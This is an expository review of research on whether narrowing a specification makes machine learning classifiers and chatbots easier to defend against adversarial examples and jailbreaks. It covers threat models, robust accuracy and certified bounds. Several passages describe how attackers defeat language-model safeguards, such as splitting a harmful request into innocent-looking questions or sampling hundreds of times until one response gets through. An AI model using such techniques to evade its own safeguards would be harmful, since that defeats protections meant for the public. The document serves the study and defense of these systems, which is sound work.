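# Does narrowing a specification make machine learning systems easier to defend against adversarial attack?

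## What counts as a specification, and the ways to narrow it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of systems that learn from data and have to keep working while somebody tries to make them fail. An early example is a spammer who rewords an email until the filter lets it through, and a more recent one is someone who rephrases a question until a chatbot gives an answer its developer forbids. Defenders have a poor record, and a natural suggestion is that they have attempted too much. A system with one thing to recognise or refuse should be easier to protect than a system with hundreds. Whether that is right depends on how the specification is narrowed.

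### Classifiers, attacks and defenses

A classifier is a program that takes an input (a photograph, a file, a message) and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs, has ten labels, including airplane, cat and dog. For most images that a classifier labels correctly, an attacker can find a change that is too small for a person to notice but makes the label wrong. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines the term more broadly, as an input designed to force a machine learning system into an erroneous output. This definition also covers attacks on chatbots, which are usually called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden requests.

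No system can withstand an attacker who can do anything, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change and know, and what resources they may use. The most common one for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Others limit the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a Euclidean distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

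Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense except small, replaceable secrets such as cryptographic keys. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and surviving an attack designed without it is weak evidence of robustness. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) classifies a test of one fixed attack on one fixed defense as non-adaptive, and says that such a test cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defense.

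Most results in this field are given as robust accuracy or attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker has changed them within the threat model. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the error the attacker wants. CIFAR-10 is a set of thumbnail images with ten possible labels. After more than a decade of work, the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have between 27% and 64% robust accuracy on it with the 8-step budget, against 82% to 94% on untouched images. The ten leaderboard models in *Auto-ART* (2026) range from 43.21% to 70.69%.

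Most of those models come from adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Each round has two steps. An inner step searches for the permitted change that raises the model's error the most, and an outer step adjusts the model to lower its error on the result:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{x'} \; L(h_\theta(x'), y)$$

Here $x'$ ranges over the permitted alterations of the input $x$, $y$ is the correct label, $h_\theta$ is the model and $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The method cannot prove that a model is robust, because another attack may succeed where the one tried failed.

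A certified radius is a proven distance within which no change to an input can alter the model's answer. If the boundary between two answers is a flat plane, the radius is just the distance from the input to the plane, $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$. Neural networks have boundaries far too crumpled for that, and Cohen and colleagues get round the problem with randomized smoothing: add random noise to many copies of the image, classify each copy, and return the most frequent label. If the winning label has probability $p_A$, the runner-up has $p_B$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then the answer cannot change within

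$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 2019 this gave correct, certified answers for 49% of test images at a distance of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels, and for 12% at a distance of 3.0.

### Three parts, four changes

A specification consists of a target set (the inputs or outputs that the system must recognise or prevent), the errors that count, and the threat model. For a malware detector, the target set might be all malicious programs, the error that counts might be passing a malicious program as benign, and the threat model might allow any rewriting that preserves the malicious behavior. Carlini and colleagues, like most writers on security, include the attacker's goals in the threat model. Separating the goals from the threat model is more useful here because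 narrowing means shrinking the target set, or counting fewer classes or errors, while the attacker's powers stay the same.

Four different changes tend to go by the name of "an easier problem". A dog detector shows them side by side.

| Change | What happens to the task | Narrowing? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer classes | Ten labels become two: dog, not dog | Yes |
| Smaller target set | The two labels become dalmatian, not dalmatian | Yes |
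| One-sided requirement | Under attack, only missed dogs count; false alarms do not | Yes |
| Weaker attacker | Each pixel may move by 4 steps instead of 8 | No |

Merging ten labels into two, such as "dog" and "not dog", produces a one-versus-rest classifier, which separates one class from all the others. The dog class stays the same, but mistaking a cat for a truck no longer counts as an error. Moving from dogs to dalmatians keeps two labels but shrinks the target class. That could easily make the task harder, because the boundary now has to separate dalmatians from other spotted dogs, where before it only had to separate dogs from boats and cats. A one-sided requirement, which covers errors in only one direction, is natural for malware detection because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, defenders may not care at all about an attacker who gets a harmless program flagged.

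Weakening the attacker can only help a model's score, whether the specification is narrow or broad, so a higher score doesn't show whether narrowing helps. It is also the easiest of the four to introduce without noticing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention jailbreaks restricted to a fixed-length prefix as an example of a toy problem researchers could study in language models. Such a problem might well be more tractable, but the model would still have to avoid all the same outputs.

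### Two senses of an adversarial error

Let $h(x)$ be the model's prediction for an input $x$, $c(x)$ the true answer, and $x'$ the input after a small change. An attack can be defined as successful when the change alters the prediction, $h(x') \neq h(x)$, or when the prediction is wrong for the changed input, $h(x') \neq c(x')$. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found both definitions in the literature, along with a hybrid, $h(x') \neq c(x)$, which compares the new prediction with the old truth. The hybrid is equivalent to the first definition whenever the model was right about the original input. All three are equivalent if the change was also too small to affect the truth, which is a safe assumption for photographs of boats and dogs but not for handwritten digits.

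In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered 20 pixels in an image of a 3, after which people read it as a 5. An overly rigid model still classified it as a 3. That model is robust in the prediction-change sense because its answer stayed the same, but in the truth sense it is wrong. They then attacked a model that came with a certificate, which proved for 87% of test digits that no pixel changes within a stated limit could move the model's prediction away from the correct label. On altered digits within that limit, the model's labels matched those of human readers in 60% of cases when a program had made the alterations and in 12% when people had made them by hand. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the prediction would stay the same even when the alterations had changed the correct label.

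This matters more when the rule matches fewer inputs. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) considers rules that answer yes only when $k$ particular yes-or-no features are all present, with every combination of features equally likely and an attacker who may flip one of them. Suppose the answer on the altered input must match the original label, as in the hybrid sense. With $k = 3$, the true rule fails on half of all inputs, because the attacker's flip changes the correct answer. A program that always says no fails on one eighth. In general, the true rule's error is $k + 1$ times that of the program that always says no, so the relative advantage of ignoring the rule grows as the rule requires more features and matches fewer inputs.

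The truth sense therefore looks like the right one, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that it usually cannot be measured, because altered inputs come without labels. Image experiments mostly compare the new prediction with the original input's label instead, and keep the changes small enough that the label should still apply. In malware and language-model work the truth sense is hard to avoid, because the test is whether a rewritten program still does its damage or a reply contains the forbidden instructions.

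### What a fair comparison needs

If a dog detector has higher robust accuracy than a ten-class model under the same attack, we can conclude very little from the difference. An attacker can succeed against the ten-class model by making it classify a cat as a truck, but the detector cannot make that error. *Physical AI* (2026) states that, as a general rule, success rates are not comparable across threat models or objectives, and a broad system and a narrow one have different objectives by construction.

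*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by testing both models on the same question, whether the picture shows a dog. Against the ten-class model, an attack on a dog picture succeeds if the answer changes to any other class, and an attack on any other picture succeeds only if the answer changes to dog. Recounting the old attack results would not be enough, because those attacks aimed for whichever boundary was nearest. The attacker has to run new attacks aimed at the dog boundary.

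Comparisons between attacks also need to match the attacker's effort. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods that scored 89% and 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each request, and a request counted as broken if the best response succeeded. The other method got one response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat (a small Meta model from 2023) 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more varied. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% reported for the best jailbreak in an earlier study. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018),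 robustness has not increased if an attack that took one second now takes ten and still works.

The two tasks also differ in chance accuracy. With equal numbers of each class, guessing gets 50% on a two-class task and 10% on a ten-class one. A robust accuracy of 60% is therefore a fifth of the way from chance to perfect accuracy for the dog detector, and more than half of the way for the ten-class model. An attacker can also push a model's accuracy well below chance by choosing inputs that the model gets wrong.

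A narrow target may also be rare, which can make accuracy misleading. One CIFAR-10 picture in ten shows a dog. A detector that always answers "not a dog" is right 90% of the time, and no attack can change its answer, so it has 90% robust accuracy and an unlimited certified radius. Results for a narrow target therefore need separate figures for misses and false alarms. Qian and colleagues dealt with the same imbalance in training by sampling dogs and non-dogs at similar rates. For chatbots, the false-alarm figure is the overblocking rate, the share of legitimate requests that a defense wrongly blocks. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, an overblocking rate of 1% means the defense refuses about 1,000 legitimate requests for every dangerous one it receives.

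With language models, the broad test may also define harm more loosely than the narrow one. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the "harmful" requests in one large jailbreak evaluation. Of the ten under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of the relevant policy, seven borderline and two plainly fine. A model that answers the harmless requests is wrongly counted as jailbroken. If the narrow system is tested with a strict definition of harm, it will seem safer even if its defenses are no better. Grading errors can also mislead. In a worked example, two systems that each fail half the time have measured failure rates of 60% and 46%, only because the grader makes different mistakes on each.

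### The case for each answer

The argument for narrowing starts from geometry. Fewer classes mean fewer decision boundaries, so an input may well be further from the nearest one. Safety margins also become easier to add. A detector that must never miss a dog can label every wolf, fox and brown blur a dog, and it will be wrong only on those pictures, whereas a ten-class model can enlarge its dog region only by shrinking the regions of other classes, such as cats. Rando and colleagues report a version of this argument for language models. An image classifier has to apply the label "guacamole" to guacamole and never to a cat, but a chatbot could refuse in every context to explain how to build explosives.

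Against this, an attacker needs only one way through. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works. Shrinking the target does not obviously shrink the number of routes to it. Rando and colleagues answer the explosives argument by pointing out that the same knowledge has many phrasings, and that an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Qian and colleagues add a worry about learning: finer labels carry information, and a model that never has to tell cats from trucks might end up with a poorer idea of what a dog is. (Their experiments on the number of classes come in the next section.)

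Under the smoothing formula, merging labels can either shrink or enlarge the certified radius. Suppose 60% of the noisy copies of a dog photograph are classified as dog and no other label gets more than 10%. The certified radius is about $0.77\sigma$. If the other nine labels are merged into "not dog", their shares add up to 40% and the radius falls to about $0.25\sigma$. The merger helps with a cat photograph whose copies are split between cat, deer and dog, because the cat and deer shares now both count toward the correct label. Retraining the model on two labels would change all these shares, so this arithmetic can't settle whether narrowing helps, but it does show that having fewer boundaries is not enough to conclude that it does.

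In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a narrow specification makes language models easier to defend. They picked a single forbidden behavior, helping a user make a bomb, because preventing it looked easier than solving the general problem, and they wrote a strict rubric for what counted as help. Writing the rubric was manageable, but every defense they tested on the models of the time, including their own, failed to enforce it against at least one attack.

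## Fewer classes to tell apart: experiments on image classifiers

An experimenter working with photographs can merge labels without changing the pictures, the network or the attacker. Qian and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10. They chose a target class, such as dog, and trained nine models that differed only in how finely they labeled everything else. The narrowest model had two labels, "dog" and "other". The next had a separate label for cats and left eight classes in "other", and so on up to all ten labels. All nine were then tested on whether a picture showed a dog.

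Each model is a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, trained adversarially against an attacker who can change an image by a limited Euclidean distance. Some classes are harder to defend than others (cats are easier to attack than airplanes), so Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes and averaged the results.

Robust accuracy on the target question rose as the number of labels fell, but unevenly. Cutting the labels from ten to six improved it little, while cutting them to four or two improved it clearly more. A typical picture also had to be altered more before the two-label model changed its answer. A defender who drops only a few irrelevant classes should therefore expect little benefit, because most of the improvement comes when very few classes remain.

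When Qian and colleagues instead trained the same series of models without attacks and tested them on untouched pictures, models with more labels did as well on the target question as models with fewer, or slightly better, as one would expect if finer labels help a model learn something useful about pictures. Under adversarial training, the extra information didn't help. A model with fewer labels could be slightly less accurate on untouched pictures and still be more accurate under attack.

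### Class counts in undefended networks

Two other studies reduced the number of classes by leaving some out. This is a bigger intervention than merging, because it changes both the training pictures and the test question. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained undefended networks on the first few labels of MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10, then on more and more of the labels. They attacked only the test pictures that a network had classified correctly, using four methods: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the picture in a single step; a randomized version of FGSM; projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps; and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. Robustness fell as the number of classes grew, with some random variation.

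Sun and colleagues describe no control for the size of the training set, so networks with more classes were presumably trained on more pictures too. In another experiment in the same paper, they varied only the amount of data. Robustness declined at first as the training set grew, and recovered only once the set was very large. Part of the decline they attribute to the number of classes could therefore come from the larger training sets.

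Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this problem by using MNIST, where networks reach similar accuracy on untouched digits however many classes they learn. They trained nine networks, on two digits up to all ten, first with every available picture and then with a fixed total of 10,000. Robustness fell as the number of digits rose both times. The fixed total allowed 5,000 pictures per digit with two digits but only 1,000 with ten. Robustness also fell when they used every picture, which avoids that imbalance, so training-set size probably does not explain the decline.

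The weakness in Li and colleagues' experiment is that they used only FGSM, an attack they call weak. They chose it partly because a strong attack might have wiped out the contrast between networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. An undefended ten-class CIFAR-10 network there has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. If a competent attacker can fool a two-class network just as completely, then Li and colleagues measured only a difference in how hard the attacker has to try. Sun and colleagues have somewhat better evidence because they also used PGD and Carlini–Wagner, but their networks had no defenses either. Both studies support the idea that extra classes make an undefended network easier to fool. Neither can show that dropping classes gives a defender a system that withstands attack, and the experiment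 with adversarial training is better evidence on that question.

### Ten detectors in place of one classifier

Sun and colleagues suggested that a system that needs many labels might be built from models that each do a simpler job. Qian and colleagues built such a system for CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training to train each of ten one-versus-rest classifiers, one per class, and took the label of whichever classifier scored highest.

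Such a combination has to be tested with adaptive attacks, and Qian and colleagues designed three. The first attacks each detector separately and succeeds if any of the resulting pictures changes the final answer. The second attacks the two highest-scoring detectors together, and the third attacks all ten as a single network. The robust accuracies below come from the most damaging of the three, with 20 steps of PGD. Each pixel value can change by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is the usual limit.

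| Network | Attacker's limit | Untouched: single model | Untouched: ten detectors | Attacked: single model | Attacked: ten detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Euclidean | 89.0% | 86.9% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Per pixel | 76.6% | 80.5% | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Euclidean | 90.6% | 88.3% | 61.2% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Per pixel | 80.7% | 84.7% | 43.9% | 44.7% |
| Small network | Euclidean | 74.3% | 75.8% | 47.4% | 55.4% |
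| Small network | Per pixel | 63.3% | 58.5% | 30.3% | 33.6% |

The larger networks gain one or two points, and the small one gains more. The method can also be combined with other kinds of adversarial training, such as TRADES, which separately penalizes a model for changing its answer under attack. The gain with TRADES is again about two points.

Qian and colleagues attribute the gain to the attacker's need to fool two detectors at once. To get a dog classified as a cat, the attacker has to push the dog detector's score very far down, or push it down while pushing the cat detector's score up. They measured how closely the best directions for attacking different detectors line up, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For each picture, they compared the correct class's detector with the other detector that lined up with it best. The average for ResNet-18 was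 only about 0.2. Attacking all ten detectors together fooled the classifier on 3,641 test pictures, and attacking them one at a time fooled it on 3,263, with 3,259 pictures common to both.

Still, a gain of two points is small. An appendix to the paper lists the single ResNet-18 twice under what seem to be the same conditions, at 62.9% and 61.7%, so two training runs can apparently differ by more than half of the gain. (The appendix also gives the Euclidean budget for the main ResNet-18 figures as 1.0, while the main text gives 0.5. At the other budget the gap is similar, 75.0% against 77.2%.) Under the Carlini–Wagner attack with the pixel limit, the single ResNet-50 was slightly more robust than the ten detectors. The experiment also compares ten networks with one. Qian and colleagues argue that size alone does not help, since ResNet-50 was no more robust than ResNet-18, but ten ordinary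 ten-class models voting together would be a closer control, and the paper reports no robust accuracy for such a group.

The test of the ten detectors did not use AutoAttack, and better attacks have often lowered a defense's score by more than two points. One model on RobustBench scored 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% under a method that works around its added component. A stronger attack on the ten detectors could easily erase their lead. The merging experiment has the same weakness, and repeating it under AutoAttack with a current model would be the natural check.

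### The best that any classifier could do

These experiments compare trained models with each other, while *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compares them with the best possible classifier. The attacker can change each training picture into any image within a region around it. If the regions around a dog picture and a cat picture overlap, the attacker can turn both into the same image, and no classifier can be sure of getting both right.

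Dai and colleagues record these overlaps in a conflict hypergraph. Each training picture is a point, and a link, called a hyperedge, joins any group of pictures from different classes whose regions all share at least one image. (In an ordinary graph a link joins only two points.) The classifier may hedge by giving each label a probability. Let $q_v$ be the probability that it gives the right label to picture $v$ after the worst permitted attack. At a shared image the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1, so the values of $q_v$ for a linked group can add up to at most 1. Dai and colleagues prove that these are the only limits. The lowest possible robust loss $L^*$, meaning the expected share of wrong answers under attack, then follows from a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear limits:

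$$1 - L^* = \max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \ge 0, \quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \ \text{ for every hyperedge } e$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of drawing picture $v$.

A case with three equally likely pictures, of a dog, a cat and a frog, can be worked by hand. Suppose that each pair of regions overlaps but no image lies in all three. Then

$$q_{dog} + q_{cat} \le 1, \qquad q_{dog} + q_{frog} \le 1, \qquad q_{cat} + q_{frog} \le 1.$$

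Adding these up and halving shows that the three values total at most 1.5, so their average is at most 1/2 and the lowest possible loss is 1/2. A classifier achieves this loss by splitting its answer evenly between the two labels for any image in an overlap. If some image lies in all three regions, the three values total at most 1 and the lowest possible loss is 2/3, which is no better than guessing.

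Merging cat and frog into "not dog" removes the conflict between the cat and the frog, leaving only the two limits that involve the dog. The best solution is then $q_{dog} = 0$ and $q_{cat} = q_{frog} = 1$, with a loss of 1/3. Merging classes only removes limits from the program, so it cannot raise the lowest possible loss. But the improvement in this case is of little use, because the optimal detector never answers "dog". If half of the pictures are dogs, a quarter are cats and a quarter are frogs, the lowest possible loss is 1/2 both before and after merging.

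A similar effect may have inflated the accuracy of the merged models in the experiment by Qian and colleagues, who report a single accuracy over all the pictures. If the test set had the usual mix of one dog in ten pictures, a two-label model that leaned toward "other" when in doubt would have scored higher for it. Measuring that gain would require separate figures for misses and false alarms. The result for the ten detectors does not have this problem, because the combined system has to name the right class out of ten.

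Dai and colleagues solved the program for real pictures, using 1,000 training pictures each of airplanes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. They also trained a large network on these three classes with TRADES. At a Euclidean budget where the lowest possible loss is close to zero, the network's loss on the training pictures was about 0.6, compared with 0.67 for guessing among three classes. The network had therefore failed to learn robust answers even for the examples it was trained on. The gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss was much larger than earlier work had found for two-class problems, and Dai and colleagues conclude that current training methods have more trouble fitting the data when there are more classes.

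The lowest possible loss is so small because CIFAR-10 pictures are far apart. On average, the nearest picture from another class is between 8 and 11 units away, depending on the class, and the regions around two pictures overlap only if the pictures are within twice the attacker's budget of each other. For all ten classes, the program was too large to solve in full, but the upper and lower bounds were nearly equal at small budgets. With a budget of 1.0, the best provably robust CIFAR-10 models of the time had a loss of 0.6, and doubling the budget raised it to 0.8, while the lowest possible loss was zero in both cases.

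At these budgets, a robust classifier of the training pictures is possible with ten classes as well as with two, so the limit lies in training. Any benefit from having fewer classes here comes from making the training problem easier. It isn't clear which part of training is at fault. Dai and colleagues tried larger networks, which helped only at the smallest budget they tested. When they removed the pictures that even an optimal classifier cannot reliably get right, the loss rose from 0.57 to 0.64.

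However, a classifier could reach the optimum by memorizing the training pictures and the regions around them, which would be little evidence of how it handles new pictures. At smaller budgets the network may fit its training pictures, as Qian and colleagues report for their own models, and still do much worse on new ones. At large budgets it does not fit even the training pictures. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, describe a setting in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponential amount of data.

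### The current record, and where it came from

Prach and Lampert also varied the amount of training data on CIFAR-10 and similar collections, and found that it was the main factor in robust performance. Results on the RobustBench leaderboard fit that finding. In April 2026 its top CIFAR-10 model had 93.68% accuracy on untouched pictures and 73.71% robust accuracy against the 8-step pixel budget. The model dates from 2024, and no entry is newer. Its developers added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. A 2018 model with plain adversarial training has 44.04% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose about 30 points between the two models with all ten classes kept, while splitting the task into ten detectors gained a ResNet-18 about one point against the same budget.

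*VanillaBench* gives a higher record, 75.28%, for a model called MeanSparse. That is its AutoAttack score, and a more suitable attack has since brought it down to 73.10%. (The range of 27% to 64% quoted from *VanillaBench* in the previous section comes from the caption to a chart, which does not match the paper's own account of the best model.)

Results are much worse on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size but 100 labels. The best model in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% accuracy on untouched pictures. The same training method, with the same network design and 50 million synthetic images, reaches 70.69% and 93.25% on CIFAR-10. The lower accuracy on untouched pictures accounts for only part of the difference, because about 76% of the pictures that the CIFAR-10 model gets right stay right under attack, compared with 57% for the CIFAR-100 model.

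The difference can't all be attributed to the number of classes, because CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many photographs per class as CIFAR-10, and its classes are narrower. A model has to tell oaks from pines, much as the dalmatian detector had to tell one spotted dog from another.

### When finer labels help

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) concluded, contrary to Qian and colleagues, that a network can answer a two-class question more robustly if it learns from finer labels. Suppose the question is "animal or vehicle" and the pictures form $k$ clusters, such as cats, dogs, cars and trucks. In their mathematical model, the cluster centers lie at right angles to each other, each at a distance of $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. They proved that a simple network trained on the two coarse labels learns averages of the cluster centers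 instead of each center separately.

A linear version shows why this is dangerous. Let the score be the input's product with the sum of the animal centers minus the sum of the vehicle centers. At the center of the cat cluster the score is $d$. The attacker can lower it by weakening every animal feature and strengthening every vehicle feature at the same time, and the score then falls by $\sqrt{kd}$ per unit of distance. To reach zero, the attacker has to move only

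$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}.$$

A network that learns each cluster separately can be robust up to a distance of order $\sqrt{d}$, so averaging reduces the robust distance by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$, or roughly three with ten clusters. Li and colleagues prove that training on the cluster labels produces this more robust network, and finer labels also improved robustness in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

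The two findings may be compatible. The proof concerns ordinary training, while the models that Qian and colleagues merged had adversarial training, which penalizes fragile averages directly, so finer labels may add less. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, although they only measured accuracy on unattacked data. Finer labels helped on a coarse question when a network had many parameters relative to its training data, but hurt when the network began to have trouble fitting the finer task. Dai and colleagues found that networks have this trouble in adversarial training, which could explain why coarse labels would work better there but not in ordinary training. Testing this conjecture would require repeating the comparison of fine and coarse labels under attack.

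Some of the loss of robustness from extra classes may also be avoidable without merging classes. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) partly attributes the loss to the usual final layer, which compares a picture's features with one reference vector per class. With many classes and many features, the picture's features are nearly at right angles to almost all of these vectors, and small changes can then shift the prediction a lot. Replacing that comparison with one based on distance improved the robustness of every model tested, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

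It also matters which classes a defender merges. Pirovano and colleagues found that finer labels never helped a network separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, but consistently helped it separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars. Attacks, too, are more likely to succeed within natural groups like these than across them. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) reports that on a robust CIFAR-10 model, the success rate of attacks aimed at getting vehicles labelled as animals can drop almost to zero. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found that in about three quarters of the errors two adversarially trained models made under attack, the wrong label was still in the right group, animal or vehicle.

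Ma and colleagues warn against concluding from their figure that an animal detector is much safer than a dog detector. The figure might suggest this because a dog detector's most dangerous boundary, with cats, remains however the other nine classes are merged. But an attacker who accepts any wrong label usually ends up with a similar class, which doesn't properly test the boundary between the groups. They designed an attack that tries every label outside the correct group in turn, which more accurately estimates how often an attacker can cross that boundary.

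Ma and colleagues also built a defense on this idea, in which one adversarially trained network chose the group and others chose the class within it. It made crossing between groups harder on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though they counted only errors of that kind. Qian and colleagues, who counted all errors, had tried a similar two-stage design and abandoned it. Their first stage resisted attacks well when it separated animals from objects, but badly when it separated the first five classes from the last five. With either split, the whole system was less robust than a single ten-class model, because the attacker could target whichever stage was weaker.

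## How the size of a target set affects its distance from everything else

The experiments on class counts compare particular networks, so a better network could overturn their results. Geometry sets limits that hold for every classifier. These limits come from concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. Any set that fills a sizeable fraction of such a space lies close to almost every point in it.

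The northern hemisphere covers half of a globe's surface. Adding a strip 0.1 radians wide (about six degrees of latitude) south of the equator raises the total to 55%. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, adding the same strip to a hemisphere raises the total above 99%. The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so with 1,000 coordinates, a typical one has a size of only about 0.03. Latitude depends on a single coordinate, so nearly every point lies close to the equator.

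*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies this fact to classifiers. When expanded by a given distance, a hemisphere grows no more than any other set that covers half of the sphere. So if a classifier labels at most half of the sphere as dogs, nearly all of the dog region lies within a short distance of points with other labels, whatever its shape.

### A limit on every classifier

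Real pictures do not cover a sphere evenly, so Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, describe them through a generator, a program that turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into a picture. They assume that the latent numbers are independent draws from a standard Gaussian (bell curve) distribution. They also assume that the generator is smooth, meaning that two latent vectors a distance $t$ apart produce pictures at most $\omega(t)$ apart, where $\omega(t)$ is small when $t$ is small.

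A classifier then sorts the pictures into classes $C_1$ to $C_K$. Let $r_{in}(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to picture $x$ that alters the prediction and produces another picture within the generator's range. (This is the prediction-change sense of an adversarial error.) Equation 2 of the paper gives a minimum for the share of pictures that a change of size $\eta$ can flip:

$$P(r_{in}(x) \le \eta) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big(\Phi\big(a_{\neq i} + \omega^{-1}(\eta)\big) - \Phi(a_{\neq i})\Big)$$

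$\Phi(s)$ is the share of the bell curve below $s$, and $a_{\neq i}$ is the point where that share equals the share of pictures outside class $i$. If class $i$ holds 10% of the pictures, then $a_{\neq i}$ is 1.28, because 90% of the bell curve lies below 1.28. $\omega^{-1}(\eta)$ is a latent distance that the attacker's budget for changing the picture is sure to cover. $\Phi(a_{\neq i} + \omega^{-1}(\eta))$ is then the smallest possible share of pictures that are either outside class $i$ or within the attacker's reach of the outside. Subtracting $\Phi(a_{\neq i})$, the share outside, leaves the share of pictures that are in class $i$ but that the attacker can move out of it. The sum adds these shares over all classes.

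When classes are equally likely, the minimum rises with the number of classes. At a latent distance of 1, it is 68% for two classes, 89% for ten, 96% for a hundred and 98% for a thousand. The measured effects of class count are in the same direction, and Fawzi and colleagues cite such measurements as support.

Networks fall far short of this limit, though. For a generator with 100 latent numbers, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that no CIFAR-10 classifier can withstand changes of more than 10% of a picture's length (the square root of its summed squared pixel values) on a quarter of the pictures. An attacker needed changes of only 0.2% to fool an adversarially trained network on that share of pictures, and about 0.02% to fool ordinary networks. Most of the weakness of those networks therefore had a cause other than this limit.

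### One rare target set

A single term of equation 2 shows what happens to one target set. Let the set have probability $p$ and let the attacker cover a latent distance of 1. Dividing the term by $p$ gives the smallest possible share of members within reach of the outside:

$$\frac{\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-p)+1\big)-(1-p)}{p}$$

Swapping the roles of the set and its surroundings gives the smallest possible share of non-members within reach of the set:

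$$\frac{\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+1\big)-p}{1-p}$$

The percentages in the table are a calculation from the theorem, not figures that Fawzi and colleagues report.

| Probability of the target set | Members within reach of the outside | Non-members within reach of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at least 68% | at least 68% |
| 0.1 | at least 89% | at least 32% |
| 0.01 | at least 96% | at least 8% |
| 0.0001 | at least 99% | at least 0.3% |

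The row for 0.01 is easy to check by hand. One percent of the bell curve lies beyond 2.33, but only 0.044% lies beyond 3.33, so 4.4% of the members are more than one unit deep. 9.2% of the curve lies beyond 1.33. Subtracting the 1% that are members leaves 8.2% of all inputs, or 8.3% of the non-members, within one unit of the set.

As the target set gets rarer, an attacker can turn fewer harmless inputs into false alarms. But it becomes easier for the attacker to cause misses, because almost every member of the set is close to an input outside it. Misses are usually the error that matters for a malware detector or a filter for dangerous requests.

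The same arithmetic applies when a defender merges labels. With ten equally likely classes, the minimum share of vulnerable pictures is 89%. Merging nine of them into "not dog" lowers that minimum to 38%. The term for dogs is unchanged, so at least 89% of dog pictures are still vulnerable. The entire drop comes from pictures of other things, which the attacker must now turn into dogs.

The percentages for members are upper limits that hold for sets of any shape, so no set with a probability of 0.01 can have more than 4.4% of its members deeper than one unit. The percentages for non-members are a best case, which a set reaches when its boundary in latent space is flat. If a rare set is scattered in many small pieces, almost all non-members can be close to it. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of two classes arranged like the squares of a checkerboard in latent space. With 100 latent numbers,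 their formula puts at least 99% of points within 0.05 of the other class, compared with 4% for a flat boundary between two equal classes. A small target set therefore makes a low rate of induced false alarms possible but does not guarantee it.

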